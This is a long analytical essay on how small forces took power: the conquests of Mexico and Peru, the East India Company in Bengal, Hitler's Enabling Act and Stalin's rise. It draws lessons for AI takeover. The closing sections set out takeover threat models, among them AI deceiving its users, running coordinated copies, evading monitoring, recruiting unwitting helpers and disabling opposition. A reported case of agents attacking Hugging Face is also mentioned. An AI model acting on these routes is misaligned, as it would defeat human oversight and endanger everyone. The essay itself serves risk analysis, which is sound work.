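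Townsend gives technology much more weight. She argues that the Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground. Steel armour stopped most arrows, crossbows and guns killed from a distance, and three horses could turn a desperate situation into a rout. When Cortés resumed the war after his flight from the city, several weeks and many battles passed before he lost a single man. He still could not have taken Tenochtitlan without allies, and Townsend agrees that greater numbers or hunger would eventually have destroyed the Spaniards if they had fought alone. But she argues that the allies stayed loyal because of the Spaniards' weapons and ships.

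Hassig explains how a few hundred men could matter so much in battles between tens of thousands. Aztec and Tlaxcalan armies had similar weapons and tactics, so neither could easily break through the other's line. Spanish guns and crossbows could open a gap, but there were too few Spaniards to exploit it. The Tlaxcalans realised they could send their own soldiers through.

A conqueror may not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined, because a small force needs only enough strength to tip the balance between two large ones. If two armies of 50,000 are evenly matched, 500 men who can break a line may decide the war, although either army could wipe them out. But the winning army is still there after the war, and the 500 have to find some other way to rule it.

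The Spanish advantage also shrank as the Aztecs studied it. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to spoil the gunners' aim, and lured two Spanish ships into shallow water and captured them. They also took guns but had no powder to fire them. Most importantly, they could not counter the ships that kept arriving from across the sea.

### Diplomatic skill

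Kokotajlo thinks the difference in technology was modest and guesses that cunning explains the rest of the conquerors' success. They made ambitious plans that worked, persuaded local people to join them, and seemed to know which promises they could break. He attributes this to experience, since Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders like these.

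He later tested the idea in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, writing down predictions before he read a long history of both conquests and scoring them afterward. He learned that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before leaving for Peru. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, so they let Pizarro past their forts and obeyed their emperor after Pizarro captured him. Kokotajlo was less sure about the Aztecs, who gathered intelligence much better than he had expected.

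The test has obvious limits. Kokotajlo judged his own predictions, and a reader pointed out that he had worded them vaguely. He used a book from the 1840s by the American historian William Prescott, part of a tradition that Dyck criticises for making brave and clever Europeans the main actors. Kokotajlo later read more history and stood by his original conclusions.

Events in Virginia support the point about experience. In 1570 a Spanish mission settled there peacefully with an Indigenous translator, Paquiquineo, who had spent years among the Spaniards. He knew what the settlers could do and when they would be weakest. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he waited until the ships had left and then led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans. Philip II of Spain cancelled further exploration of that coast.

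Cortés's diplomacy in Mexico was less impressive. The archaeologist David Carballo says in Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* that Native people were coaching Cortés "all the time". The Totonacs, his first allies, told him about Tlaxcala and guided him there. The city of Cholula had gone over to the Aztecs, and Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted Cortés to massacre its leaders, both to test his loyalty and to win the city back. Much of what looks like Spanish cunning may have been Tlaxcalan. The Spanish themselves decided on the massacre at the festival, which nearly destroyed the expedition.

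Cortés hid his weaknesses skilfully. He knew that hurricanes would stop the supply ships from the middle of summer, and that his guns would be useless without fresh powder. His allies, who had no ocean-going ships, almost certainly did not know this. Hassig argues that Cortés pushed them to keep fighting into the farming season, though it did them great harm, and did not tell them how soon his main contribution could run out.

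Some of the alliances also rested on terror. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten villages while fighting Tlaxcala, and that its people chose to become Spanish subjects rather than see their families killed. Townsend thinks this fear decided the alliance, while Hassig stresses the chance to win a war that Tlaxcala was losing against the Aztecs. The two explanations are compatible, since the Tlaxcalans could not withstand a second powerful enemy and badly needed an ally.

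### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, which was disease. Smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa killed a huge share of the people of the Americas, who had no immunity to them. Barnett cited estimates that between 60% and 90% of the Incas had died, and he thought the lack of similar epidemics in Asia explained why the Portuguese took only ports there. If he is right, the conquests depended on epidemics and are weak evidence of what small forces can do with slightly better weapons alone.

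Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without help from disease. He also argued that allowing for disease makes conquests like these only slightly less surprising. If a small force with modest advantages conquers a region 10,000 times its size after disease has destroyed 90% of the region's strength, it has still conquered the equivalent of a region 1,000 times its size.

Barnett argued that a country that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its strength, because it stops functioning as a country. Its chain of command collapses, survivors are sick or caring for the sick, and nobody plants the crops. An epidemic that nobody understands can also set people against each other, whereas an outside enemy may unite them. He thought that even an Inca expedition could have taken Madrid if 90% of Spaniards had just died. Kokotajlo doubted it, because the Incas would have lacked the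 technology and experience.

Both were arguing about a figure that is too high for the years of conquest in Mexico. Hassig estimates that smallpox killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year of its arrival in the Valley of Mexico in October 1520. Losses neared 90% only after several more epidemics over the following century. Smallpox also struck both sides. If it killed 40% of the potential soldiers everywhere, an allied army of 60,000 would have numbered 100,000 without the epidemic, but the Aztec army would have been larger in the same proportion. The 600 Spaniards, most of whom were immune, would then have been 0.6% of the attackers instead of 1%.

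The disruption caused by smallpox may have helped the Spaniards win, though the death toll alone does not explain their victory. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua, only a few months into his reign. The Aztecs had already lost many nobles, and their new ruler had no time to regain control of wavering subject cities before the Spaniards returned. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise on why Cortés won, treats viruses as at least as significant as military technology.

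Kokotajlo's best argument against Barnett is that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for months before the epidemic began. This depends on Cortés's own story about arresting Moctezuma early on, which Townsend rejects. By October 1520 the Aztecs had driven Cortés out and killed more than half his men. He had gained his allies without the help of disease, but he won the war only after the epidemic began.

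In Peru the epidemic mattered most because it killed the emperor, which led to a war between his sons. Kokotajlo accepts this but points out that civil wars are common anyway. He added a caveat limiting his essay's conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three histories. The caveat was sensible, because Pizarro's plan relied on a divided empire and nothing in the evidence suggests that 168 men could have overthrown a united one.

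Someone suggested settling the dispute by looking at other societies that had lost most of their people. Kokotajlo mentioned the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in the 14th century, but no small band of outsiders took over a kingdom there. This is weak evidence that plague alone is not enough for such a conquest, because no immune outsiders with unfamiliar weapons arrived in Europe at the time.

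### Expeditions that failed

Anyone who searches history for small forces that won will find some, so the argument must also account for those that lost. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes. He thinks it would be too much of a coincidence for all three of his conquerors to come from the same small corner of Europe within about 30 years. He adds that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts alongside a few successes.

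Some other Spanish expeditions in the Americas failed. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, led an expedition to Florida in 1528. He lost contact with his ships, ran out of food and came under repeated attack. Four of the roughly 300 men who had gone inland reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto had fought beside Pizarro in Peru and had more men than either Pizarro or Cortés had started with. He spent three years marching through what is now the southern United States and won battles there, but founded no colony and died of fever.

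| Expedition | Europeans at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | Maya warriors drove it off, and about half died |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 450 | Captured the Aztec capital with Indigenous allies |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 inland | Four known survivors |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33 | 168 | Captured the emperor, then Cuzco |
| Alvarado, Ecuador, 1534 | About 500 | Many died in the snow, and rivals had arrived first |
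| De Soto, North America, 1539–43 | About 600 | About half died, with no territory gained |

Portugal also failed in China, where fleets drove its ships away from the coast near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522. A reader replying to *Predictions questions about conquistadors* says that the Portuguese achieved nothing significant in Japan and even less in China, and that their African ports were precarious. The reader adds that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to overthrow. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

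These failures make the odds of success look worse, though a small force can still occasionally conquer a large region. The only way to estimate the odds would be to count all the attempts, which nobody in the debate has done. The failures also suggest when small forces win. Cortés and Pizarro attacked empires with a ruler to capture, stores of food to take, and resentful subjects or rivals to recruit. De Soto and Narváez found many separate societies, so beating one did not give them control of the next. Another reader, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, makes a similar point about Africa and Brazil, where local people sometimes played the Europeans against each other.

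Today's world has no single emperor, so an AI that captured one government would still face nearly 200 others. But a few companies supply most of the world's advanced chips and cloud computing, and controlling one of them could give an AI influence far beyond one country.

### Whose victory it was

The historians whom Dyck reviews describe the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a Mesoamerican war in which the Spaniards took part. They ask why so many different groups joined the war and what each wanted from it, and they think it is misleading to ask how so few Spaniards beat so many people. Hassig thinks Indigenous leaders, not Cortés, were probably in command when large armies were in the field.

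If this is right, the Aztecs may have lost to a stronger army rather than to a tiny force. Most of the attackers were subjects or former subjects of the Aztecs. Some came from Tetzcoco, the empire's second city, where a prince named Ixtlilxochitl wanted the throne and used the Spaniards to help him get it.

The allies won the war but did not get the outcome they had fought for. According to Carballo's *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), a victorious city in central Mexico usually took tribute and left the losers to run their own affairs, so the allies expected something similar. But Spain was building an empire and meant to control politics, religion and trade directly.

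The Spaniards' local allies lost their power gradually. When the Aztec capital fell, there were about 1,000 Spaniards in a country of millions, and Restall describes Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala as the cities best placed to dominate the region. He dates the end of the conquest to 1547. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government for the rest of the century and sent soldiers on further Spanish campaigns. But its leaders, once partners of the Spaniards, were now petitioning the Crown for freedom from tribute in return for their military help, according to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*.

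Allies who resisted did worse. During the siege Cortés hanged the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl as a deserter, although Hassig thinks he was probably going home for the planting season. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel Maya helped Alvarado defeat their neighbours, then rose against him twice and lost. By the time each group could see the danger, the Spaniards were less dependent on its help.

One critic told Kokotajlo that the Spaniards did not conquer Mexico in the 1520s, because most people there were not yet under their control. Kokotajlo answered that the decisive point is when the last realistic chance to drive out the invaders passes, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This test is useful but difficult to apply. In August 1521, the Spaniards' indigenous allies probably could have killed every Spaniard in the Valley of Mexico, but they had no pressing reason to, more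 ships would have come, and further epidemics were about to weaken them.

### What carries over to AI

Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover as a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers, rather than the usual war between humans and robots. The group with the advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers, and humans who obey them put down other humans' rebellions. The conquest of Mexico fits this scenario better than the conquest of Peru does. The Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards to help fight their own war, and the Spaniards gradually became the dominant side.

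The parallel is strongest when people losing a war accept help from an AI, as Tlaxcala accepted help from the Spaniards. The AI could hide how much it depended on them, as Cortés hid his dependence on gunpowder. At least at first, the AI would not need to be strong enough to beat everyone.

An AI would differ greatly from a 16th-century army in how it gets supplies. The army could take food from the countryside and reuse spent bullets. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's essay argues that conquest has become rarer partly because modern armies need fuel, precision parts and electronics that they cannot pillage. An AI could not live off a captured countryside either, because it needs working power stations and chip factories.

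The conquerors also had a state behind them. Kokotajlo says that they more or less completed their conquests without support from home, and that these were cases of private groups defeating states. Cortés was indeed disobeying his governor, but Hassig finds that new arrivals more than doubled his Spanish force before the siege, and Townsend counts ten ships that reached him in 1520 and early 1521. Townsend thinks the prospect of endless reinforcements mattered more than any weapon he had with him. Without Spanish support, his campaign might well have ended with the flight from Tenochtitlan.

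Spain could send the conquistadors more soldiers. An AI's nearest equivalent would be to make more copies of itself, which it could do within minutes if it had the computers to run them. People own those computers and could switch many of them off, whereas the Aztecs could do nothing about shipyards in Seville. People would lose this advantage if an AI controlled enough data centres that nobody else could reach.

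The Aztecs did not even have a word for the Spanish, and the Incas had no warning from Mexico. People today build AI systems, study them for years and can spread news of a failed takeover attempt around the world within hours, so a second AI that tried the same method would face people better informed than Atahualpa was when he met Pizarro. But AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including histories of conquest, so they would start with far more knowledge of people than Cortés had of Mexico. People also still cannot reliably tell what a system's aims are.

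The Aztecs also had no Spaniards fighting for them, and almost all the horses, steel and gunpowder were on the Spanish side until it was too late. In a war against an AI, people would probably have other AI systems to help them, unless those systems had joined the attacker. Kokotajlo replies that this might not be enough, because the conquistadors won while fighting among themselves, and he expects AI systems to be good at coordinating. But the Spaniards' quarrels did create openings. The people of Tenochtitlan rebelled while Cortés was away dealing with Narváez, and Manco rebelled when Almagro had taken hundreds of men to Chile. Neither revolt drove the Spaniards out for good, but both came close, and people who controlled capable AI systems of their own would have a better chance of exploiting such a split.

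## Power taken from inside: Bengal and Germany

The British East India Company and Adolf Hitler rose with far more help from people who already held power than Cortés and Pizarro, who entered empires where nobody knew them. They needed help from bankers, a general, an emperor, a president and a parliament, most of whom expected to stay in charge. An AI without an army would need similar help, so it matters why these people helped and when they could still have stopped.

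### How a trading company came to rule Bengal

The East India Company was a private business, founded in London in 1600, and for about 150 years it mostly traded. Bengal was the richest province of the Mughal empire. By the 1750s its governor, the nawab, was practically independent, and the Company had a fort and warehouses in the province, at Calcutta.

The nawab's government relied on a family of bankers, the Jagat Seths, who minted its coins and collected and transferred its taxes. The historian William Dalrymple writes in Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* that a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, turned the family against him by demanding 30 million rupees and then striking the head of the bank for saying this was impossible. The family had helped put Siraj's grandfather on the throne and now wanted to replace Siraj. It knew the Company well, having lent it about 400,000 rupees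 a year between 1718 and 1730.

Siraj had captured Calcutta in 1756, and the Company sent Robert Clive from Madras to retake it. Clive had done so and was preparing to leave in March 1757 when the bankers' envoys drew him into their plot. The conspirators also recruited Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, by promising him the throne. At Plassey on 23 June, about 3,000 Company soldiers, roughly 2,100 of them Indian, met an army of about 50,000. Mir Jafar and two other commanders kept their troops out of the fighting, and Siraj fled. Fewer than 30 of the Company's men died.

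Dalrymple calls this a "palace coup", according to the Lowy Institute's *Original corporate raiders*, a review of his book on the Company. The term fits because officers decided the result by standing aside, as they often do in coups. Jean Law, the French commander in Bengal, thought the bankers had started the affair and that the English could not have managed it without them.

Mir Jafar became nawab, but he had promised the Company more money than he could pay. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the taxes of three districts. Mir Qasim then built up his own army and tried to end the Company's trading privileges, which led to war. In 1763 he had the two heads of the Jagat Seth family killed. The Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne, and in 1764 it defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, who included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam.

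In 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. He kept his title and gained an income from provinces that had been sending him little. The Company stopped paying him in the early 1770s.

The taxes paid for soldiers, most of them Indian. European drill had at first given such troops an enormous advantage. In 1746, a force of 700 Indian soldiers trained by the French beat more than 10,000 Mughal cavalry in a few minutes. But Indian states learned the same methods within about 20 years. The Marathas, a powerful confederacy in western and central India, surrounded and defeated a Company army in 1779, and the southern state of Mysore destroyed a division of 3,800 men in 1780. According to the Lowy Institute review, the Company would have lost completely if the Marathas, Mysore and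 Hyderabad had stayed allied.

Dalrymple argues that money mattered more than weapons after that. By the end of the century, Bengal gave the Company a yearly surplus of 25 million rupees, while the Maratha leader Mahadji Scindia struggled to get 1.2 million from his home territory. The Company also had a reputation for repaying its debts, so bankers across India competed to lend to it. Its army grew from 115,000 soldiers in 1798 to 155,000 within a few years and 195,000 in the following decade, about twice the size of the British army. Ships and troops from Britain also helped. The bankers never decided together that the Company should govern India. Each lent to the borrower most likely to repay, and the loans paid for an army that conquered the other borrowers. The Jagat Seths gained little from this, because the Company replaced them as the government's bankers in 1782.

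### How the Company lost its power

A famine killed at least a million people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770 while the Company went on collecting taxes. By 1772 the Company could not pay its debts and asked the British government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and in return limited its dividends and reorganised its government in India. In 1784 Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a board of ministers. The Company fought such interference, and Open's *The First Predator* recounts how it successfully argued that the *diwani* was its own property, not the Crown's.

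The Company's soldiers turned against it in May 1857. Many suspected that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would have offended Hindus and Muslims, and many resented the Company's recent seizure of the kingdom of Awadh. Most of the Indian regiments in its Bengal army mutinied or were disarmed by nervous British officers. But the Company's separate armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, and so did many Sikh and Gurkha troops and several Indian princes. The revolt failed, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India from the Company to the Crown.

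The Company therefore lost control to London, and the Indians who had helped it did not get their power back. British rule lasted until 1947. Parliament could discipline the Company because it controlled things the Company needed, including its charter, emergency loans and the Royal Navy. The Company also could not rule without Indian soldiers, but they would have had to act together to use that leverage.

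*Precedents for the Unprecedented* treats the East India Company as a template for AI systems that people introduce to manage trade, logistics or finance and that end up governing, perhaps without a single dramatic coup. The Company is an awkward example of a gradual takeover because it won its position through a coup and a war. It is better evidence that a hired helper can become the ruler when its employers need it for their own quarrels.

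### Hitler's change of method

Hitler first tried to take power by force. On 8 November 1923 he and his armed followers burst into a Munich beer hall where Bavaria's leaders were holding a meeting, and made them promise at gunpoint to support a march on Berlin. Once free, the leaders broke the promise and called in troops and police. The next day police fired on the marchers, and about 20 people died. Hitler received a five-year sentence for treason and left prison after about a year.

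He then sought power through elections, with the same aim. Politika's *Abdication and political collapse* recounts how he told Germany's supreme court, at the trial of three officers in September 1930, that his party would take power legally. The party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932. By November its share had fallen to 33%, so votes alone had not given Hitler control of the government and might never have done so.

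Conservatives around Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, had little popular support and wanted to use Hitler's. According to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*, they shared his dislike of the democratic republic. Papen helped persuade the elderly president, Paul von Hindenburg, to appoint Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The cabinet contained only two other Nazis, and Papen became vice-chancellor. When a friend objected, Papen told him that they would have pushed Hitler into a corner within two months.

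Papen had counted ministers but given too little weight to what they controlled. One of the Nazis, Wilhelm Frick, became interior minister. The other, Hermann Göring, took charge of the police in Prussia, which covered more than half of Germany, and enlisted tens of thousands of the party's men as auxiliaries. After an arsonist burned the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending basic rights "until further notice", and they remained suspended until 1945. The government began arresting Communists. In the election on 5 March, the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and their conservative partners 8%.

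### The vote that made Hitler independent of parliament

Hitler now asked the parliament, the Reichstag, to let his cabinet make laws without it for four years, even laws that departed from the constitution. This Enabling Act needed two-thirds of the votes. It had limits on paper, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*. New laws could not affect the existence of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the German states. The president kept his powers, and the Act would lapse in 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced Hitler's.

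The Catholic Centre Party, which had defended the republic, was the largest group whose vote was in doubt. Hitler promised its leader, Ludwig Kaas, that the party would survive and the state would respect Catholic schools and the Church. He assured wavering deputies that they would be safe, while armed Nazis stood guard inside and outside the chamber, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The Enabling Act abolishes the separation of powers*. On 23 March the Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The 81 Communist deputies were in prison, in hiding or abroad.

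The arrests changed how much the Centre's refusal could have achieved. With all 647 deputies present, the government would have needed 432 votes and could not have reached them without the Centre. Only 538 deputies voted, so it needed 359:

| If these parties had voted no | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats only (the actual vote) | 444 | 94 | Passes |
| Also the Centre | 372 | 166 | Passes with 69% |
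| Also the Centre and the Bavarian People's Party | 353 | 185 | Fails by six votes |

The Centre could no longer block the bill without its smaller Bavarian sister party. The deputies could not be sure of these numbers beforehand, but anyone thinking of refusing had reason to fear provoking the Nazis and still losing. Before the vote, the Reichstag also changed its rules so that deputies who stayed away without an excuse counted as present, which made a boycott useless.

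Politika tests three common explanations for the Centre's vote and finds each too simple. Fear cannot fully explain it, because the Social Democrats faced more violence and still voted no. Sympathy for Nazi ideas is hard to reconcile with the deputies' anguish. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the Centre, voted yes with his colleagues even though he had told them that morning that nobody had ever asked a parliament for anything so monstrous.

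The remaining explanation is that the deputies did not know what Hitler would do, as one of them claimed after the war. Politika rejects this because Kaas had publicly warned in early March that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power, and a confidential party memo discussed the fate of Italy's Catholic party under Fascism. It concludes that the deputies found reasons to believe Hitler after they had decided to give in. The evidence that they knew his aims is convincing, but they may still have misjudged how quickly he would achieve them. Misjudgment explains Papen's choice in January much better than the Centre's in March. If this account of the Centre is right, clear warnings about a power-seeker are not enough to stop people from helping it.

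The Enabling Act's safeguards did little. The Centre dissolved itself in July 1933, and nine days later the government banned all parties but its own. It abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934. When Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the president's powers, and soldiers swore an oath to him personally. After the Act, the Reichstag passed seven laws and the government 986, by the Bundestag's count.

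### Why each step found enough support

The helpers in both countries had different motives and left themselves different ways out:

| Who helped | What they expected | When they could still withdraw | What made withdrawal costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagat Seths | A friendlier nawab, with the Company as hired muscle | Before Plassey | Siraj would have punished them if he had discovered the plot |
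| Mir Jafar | The throne | Until the battle | He had already betrayed Siraj, and later depended on Company troops |
| Shah Alam | A steady income | In 1765, from a weak position | He had just lost a war to the Company |
| Indian soldiers and lenders | Regular pay and interest | At any time, if enough left together | Those who left alone lost their pay or their best customer |
| Papen and Hindenburg | A popular chancellor they could control | Until mid-1934, if the army agreed | A clash with the Nazis, and perhaps the return of parties they disliked |
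| Centre Party | Survival, and protection for the Church | 23 March 1933 | Reprisals, and little hope of winning without the Bavarians |

In 1757 the Jagat Seths had to decide only whether to hire a London company's soldiers against a nawab who had threatened them. Nobody asked them whether the company should rule India, and they would surely have said no. Each later step likewise needed the consent of only a few people, who compared it with their other choices at the time. Shah Alam would have had an empty treasury without the grant of 1765, and Papen would have stayed out of office without Hitler. Everyone whose agreement a step required could therefore accept it, even if almost all of them would have rejected the final result.

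Earlier steps also changed whose consent the next one required. The Company's victory at Plassey gave it a nawab who depended on its troops, and the arrests of Communists reduced the number of votes Hitler needed. Some people spared by the early steps had lost their natural allies by the time they were targeted. Papen criticised the regime in a speech in June 1934. Two weeks later Hitler's men murdered two of Papen's aides, along with many other opponents and rivals. The army accepted the killings because they also removed the leaders of the Nazi storm troopers, its competitors.

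These cases can make such bargains look more dangerous than they usually are, because people tend to remember the ones that went wrong. Established politicians sometimes contain a partner they distrust. French Communists, for example, sat in the cabinet after the Second World War but never held the interior ministry, which ran the police, and the prime minister dismissed them in May 1947. The comparison suggests that what a new partner controls matters more than how many seats it has.

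### Stalin and superhuman ability

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) concerns the possibility of a small team building an AI that quickly goes from unimpressive to superintelligent. In the discussion that followed, one participant pointed out that Joseph Stalin had become dictator of the Soviet Union with ordinary human intelligence and charisma, and asked why an AI could not do the same. People expect to shut down any AI they catch seeking power by bad means. Stalin's colleagues could have jailed him for the same reason but didn't.

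Another participant agreed that an AI might rise in this way, but stressed that Stalin already held a powerful post, was willing to wait, and took over a state that others had built and supplied. This participant expects a successful AI takeover to happen in much the same way, with the AI making and later breaking alliances, and thinks it would take time.

Stalin's rise fits this reply well. He became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. Lenin, the party's founder, dictated a note advising his colleagues to remove him. They heard it in May 1924, after Lenin's death, but kept Stalin in the post, partly because Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev wanted his help against Leon Trotsky. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and turned on Bukharin in 1928. Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin had each helped Stalin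 weaken people who might later have protected them. He eventually had all three killed, as well as Trotsky.

Stalin's rise shows that superhuman ability isn't necessary, but not how likely such a rise is. Thousands of Bolsheviks were ambitious, and only one became dictator. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve goals in many fields, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes more from the authority and trust that lead many people to cooperate than from intelligence, and that training AI to do tasks such as coding does not add much of either authority or trust. This is a good reason to doubt that a brilliant system would automatically become powerful. It is much less reassuring about a system of moderate ability that people have put in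 a position like Stalin's as general secretary.

### What an AI would lack, and what it would have

An AI is not a citizen, so it can't stand for election or legally hold an office like Hitler's or Stalin's. The East India Company, a foreign corporation, had a similar handicap in Bengal, and it ruled through people who did have a claim to office. It kept nawabs on the throne and issued coins in the Mughal emperor's name until 1835. An AI could likewise work through a minister or chief executive who followed its advice. But that person might start to act independently, as Mir Qasim did, and an AI without soldiers of its own would find them harder to replace than the Company found him.

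People also tend to assume that a colleague shares some of their interests. Stalin's rivals knew that he wanted the revolution to survive, as they did, and the German conservatives were right that Hitler despised the republic. An AI would benefit less from this assumption, since it shares no nation, class or family with its users. But people who think of it as a tool may not suspect it of ambition, much as many leading Bolsheviks underestimated Stalin because they took him for a dull administrator.

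An AI's greatest advantage over Stalin would be that it can be in many places at once. Stalin had to fill posts with people who might betray him, while an AI could fill them with copies of itself. It could also serve rivals at the same time. If Stalin, Trotsky, Zinoviev and Bukharin had all relied on the same AI adviser, and its copies had worked together, the AI would have gained influence whoever won. None of the four would have wanted to give up the adviser while the other three kept it.

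Serving everyone would also give more people a chance to catch the AI. The four men could have compared the advice they received, and proof that one copy had lied would have cast doubt on every copy. Developers can test copies of an AI in thousands of simulated jobs before giving it a real one, though the AI might recognise the simulation. Stalin's colleagues had no such test in 1922.

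## Scenarios of sudden seizure

In a sudden seizure, an AI would prepare in secret and then act too fast for people to organise a response, whereas Stalin's rivals had years to stop him. The AI would need fewer allies than a coup leader or a politician, but it would have to get very complicated things right in the physical world with little or no practice.

### Four stages

The AI would first have to gain freedom to act, either on computers outside its developers' control or on the developers' own computers while appearing to do its assigned work. Monitoring would have to keep failing for as long as the preparations lasted. The AI might not need any human help if people were not paying attention. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 managed a crude version of this stage for several days.

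The AI would then have to gather money, computing power and equipment, and the scenario assumes that nobody traces these to an AI. Its most important need would be people, because someone has to rent buildings, sign for deliveries, install machines and do laboratory work, though many of them could do so without knowing they were helping an AI. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over, including hacking, social manipulation and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

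Disabling the opposition is the hardest stage to do quietly. At about the same time, the AI would have to disable almost everyone who could stop it, including armed forces, data centre operators and other AI systems. It would need people to operate weapons unless machines already did so, and it would need everyone else to hesitate. Coup plotters can count on some hesitation because officers expect to live tolerably under whoever wins, but people who thought an AI meant to kill them would have no such reason to wait.

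Secrecy makes this stage more violent. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, distinguishes weapons that can work as open threats, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret. An AI with a secret weapon could not threaten opponents into surrender, because they could neutralise the weapon once they learned of it, so the AI would have to use the weapon to benefit from it.

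Finally, the AI would have to keep power. Unless it was already self-sufficient, it would need tens of millions of people to return to work and obey it soon after it had attacked them.

### A far superior intelligence

In Yudkowsky's version, these stages almost merge into one. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) argues that AI will not level off at human ability. His evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day. Yudkowsky then argues that a capable enough system with even a moderate connection to the outside world would have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure. In his example, the AI uses commercial laboratories and one bribed or persuaded person, who doesn't know the client is an AI,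 to make microscopic machines. These copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

With the machines, an AI needs the cooperation of only a few people for a short time, and none of them knows anything worth revealing. If the machines could also generate power and make chips, the objection from AI Impacts that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone would no longer apply.

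Yudkowsky's examples show that AI can far outperform people at some tasks, but they are weaker evidence about building things. The rules of Go are fully known, so AlphaZero could practise on millions of simulated games that were exactly like real ones. No simulation of a laboratory is that accurate. He also points out that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since the AI system AlphaFold 2 began predicting their shapes. But AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades.

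Yudkowsky offers the microscopic machines only as an example, so disproving them would not refute him. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also tells a disaster story with the caveat that nobody can know how events would go. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it, because the champion has a long record of beating beginners. No AI has a record of conquering societies. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* complains that writers on AI risk often assert a takeover without much detail, pointing to abilities such as advanced nanotechnology or self-improvement. A review in Lawfare says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed.

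### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI would not need superintelligence to defeat humanity, because systems no more capable than people could win by numbers.

He assumes that the first AI able to do nearly any job a person can do remotely arrives around 2036. Using figures adapted from a report by Cotra, he estimates that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. If the training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies for the next year. That is over 100 times the membership of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.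 The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well at first, apart from scattered incidents, while companies put them to work throughout the economy. Like rebels before a revolution, the copies would avoid hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to act together. Since people could shut down the data centres, the AIs would want a "headquarters" where they could safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies could legally own it. The AIs might recruit these allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover.

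In his view, keeping human-level AI rare would not remove the danger, because a single escaped copy would have plenty of computers to run on and little competition for them. It could make more copies of itself on servers rented by a few human allies, who would appear to be using them for financial trading.

Karnofsky's argument is conditional on AI systems coordinating to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons they might do so to other essays. Without that condition, the 300 million copies are workers, some of which could guard against the others.

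Later in 2022, a critic of the essay doubted that anyone could put so many copies to use so quickly. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before the staff could do much. More capable AIs might supervise the rest, but new products would still need prototypes, trials and regulatory review, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up.

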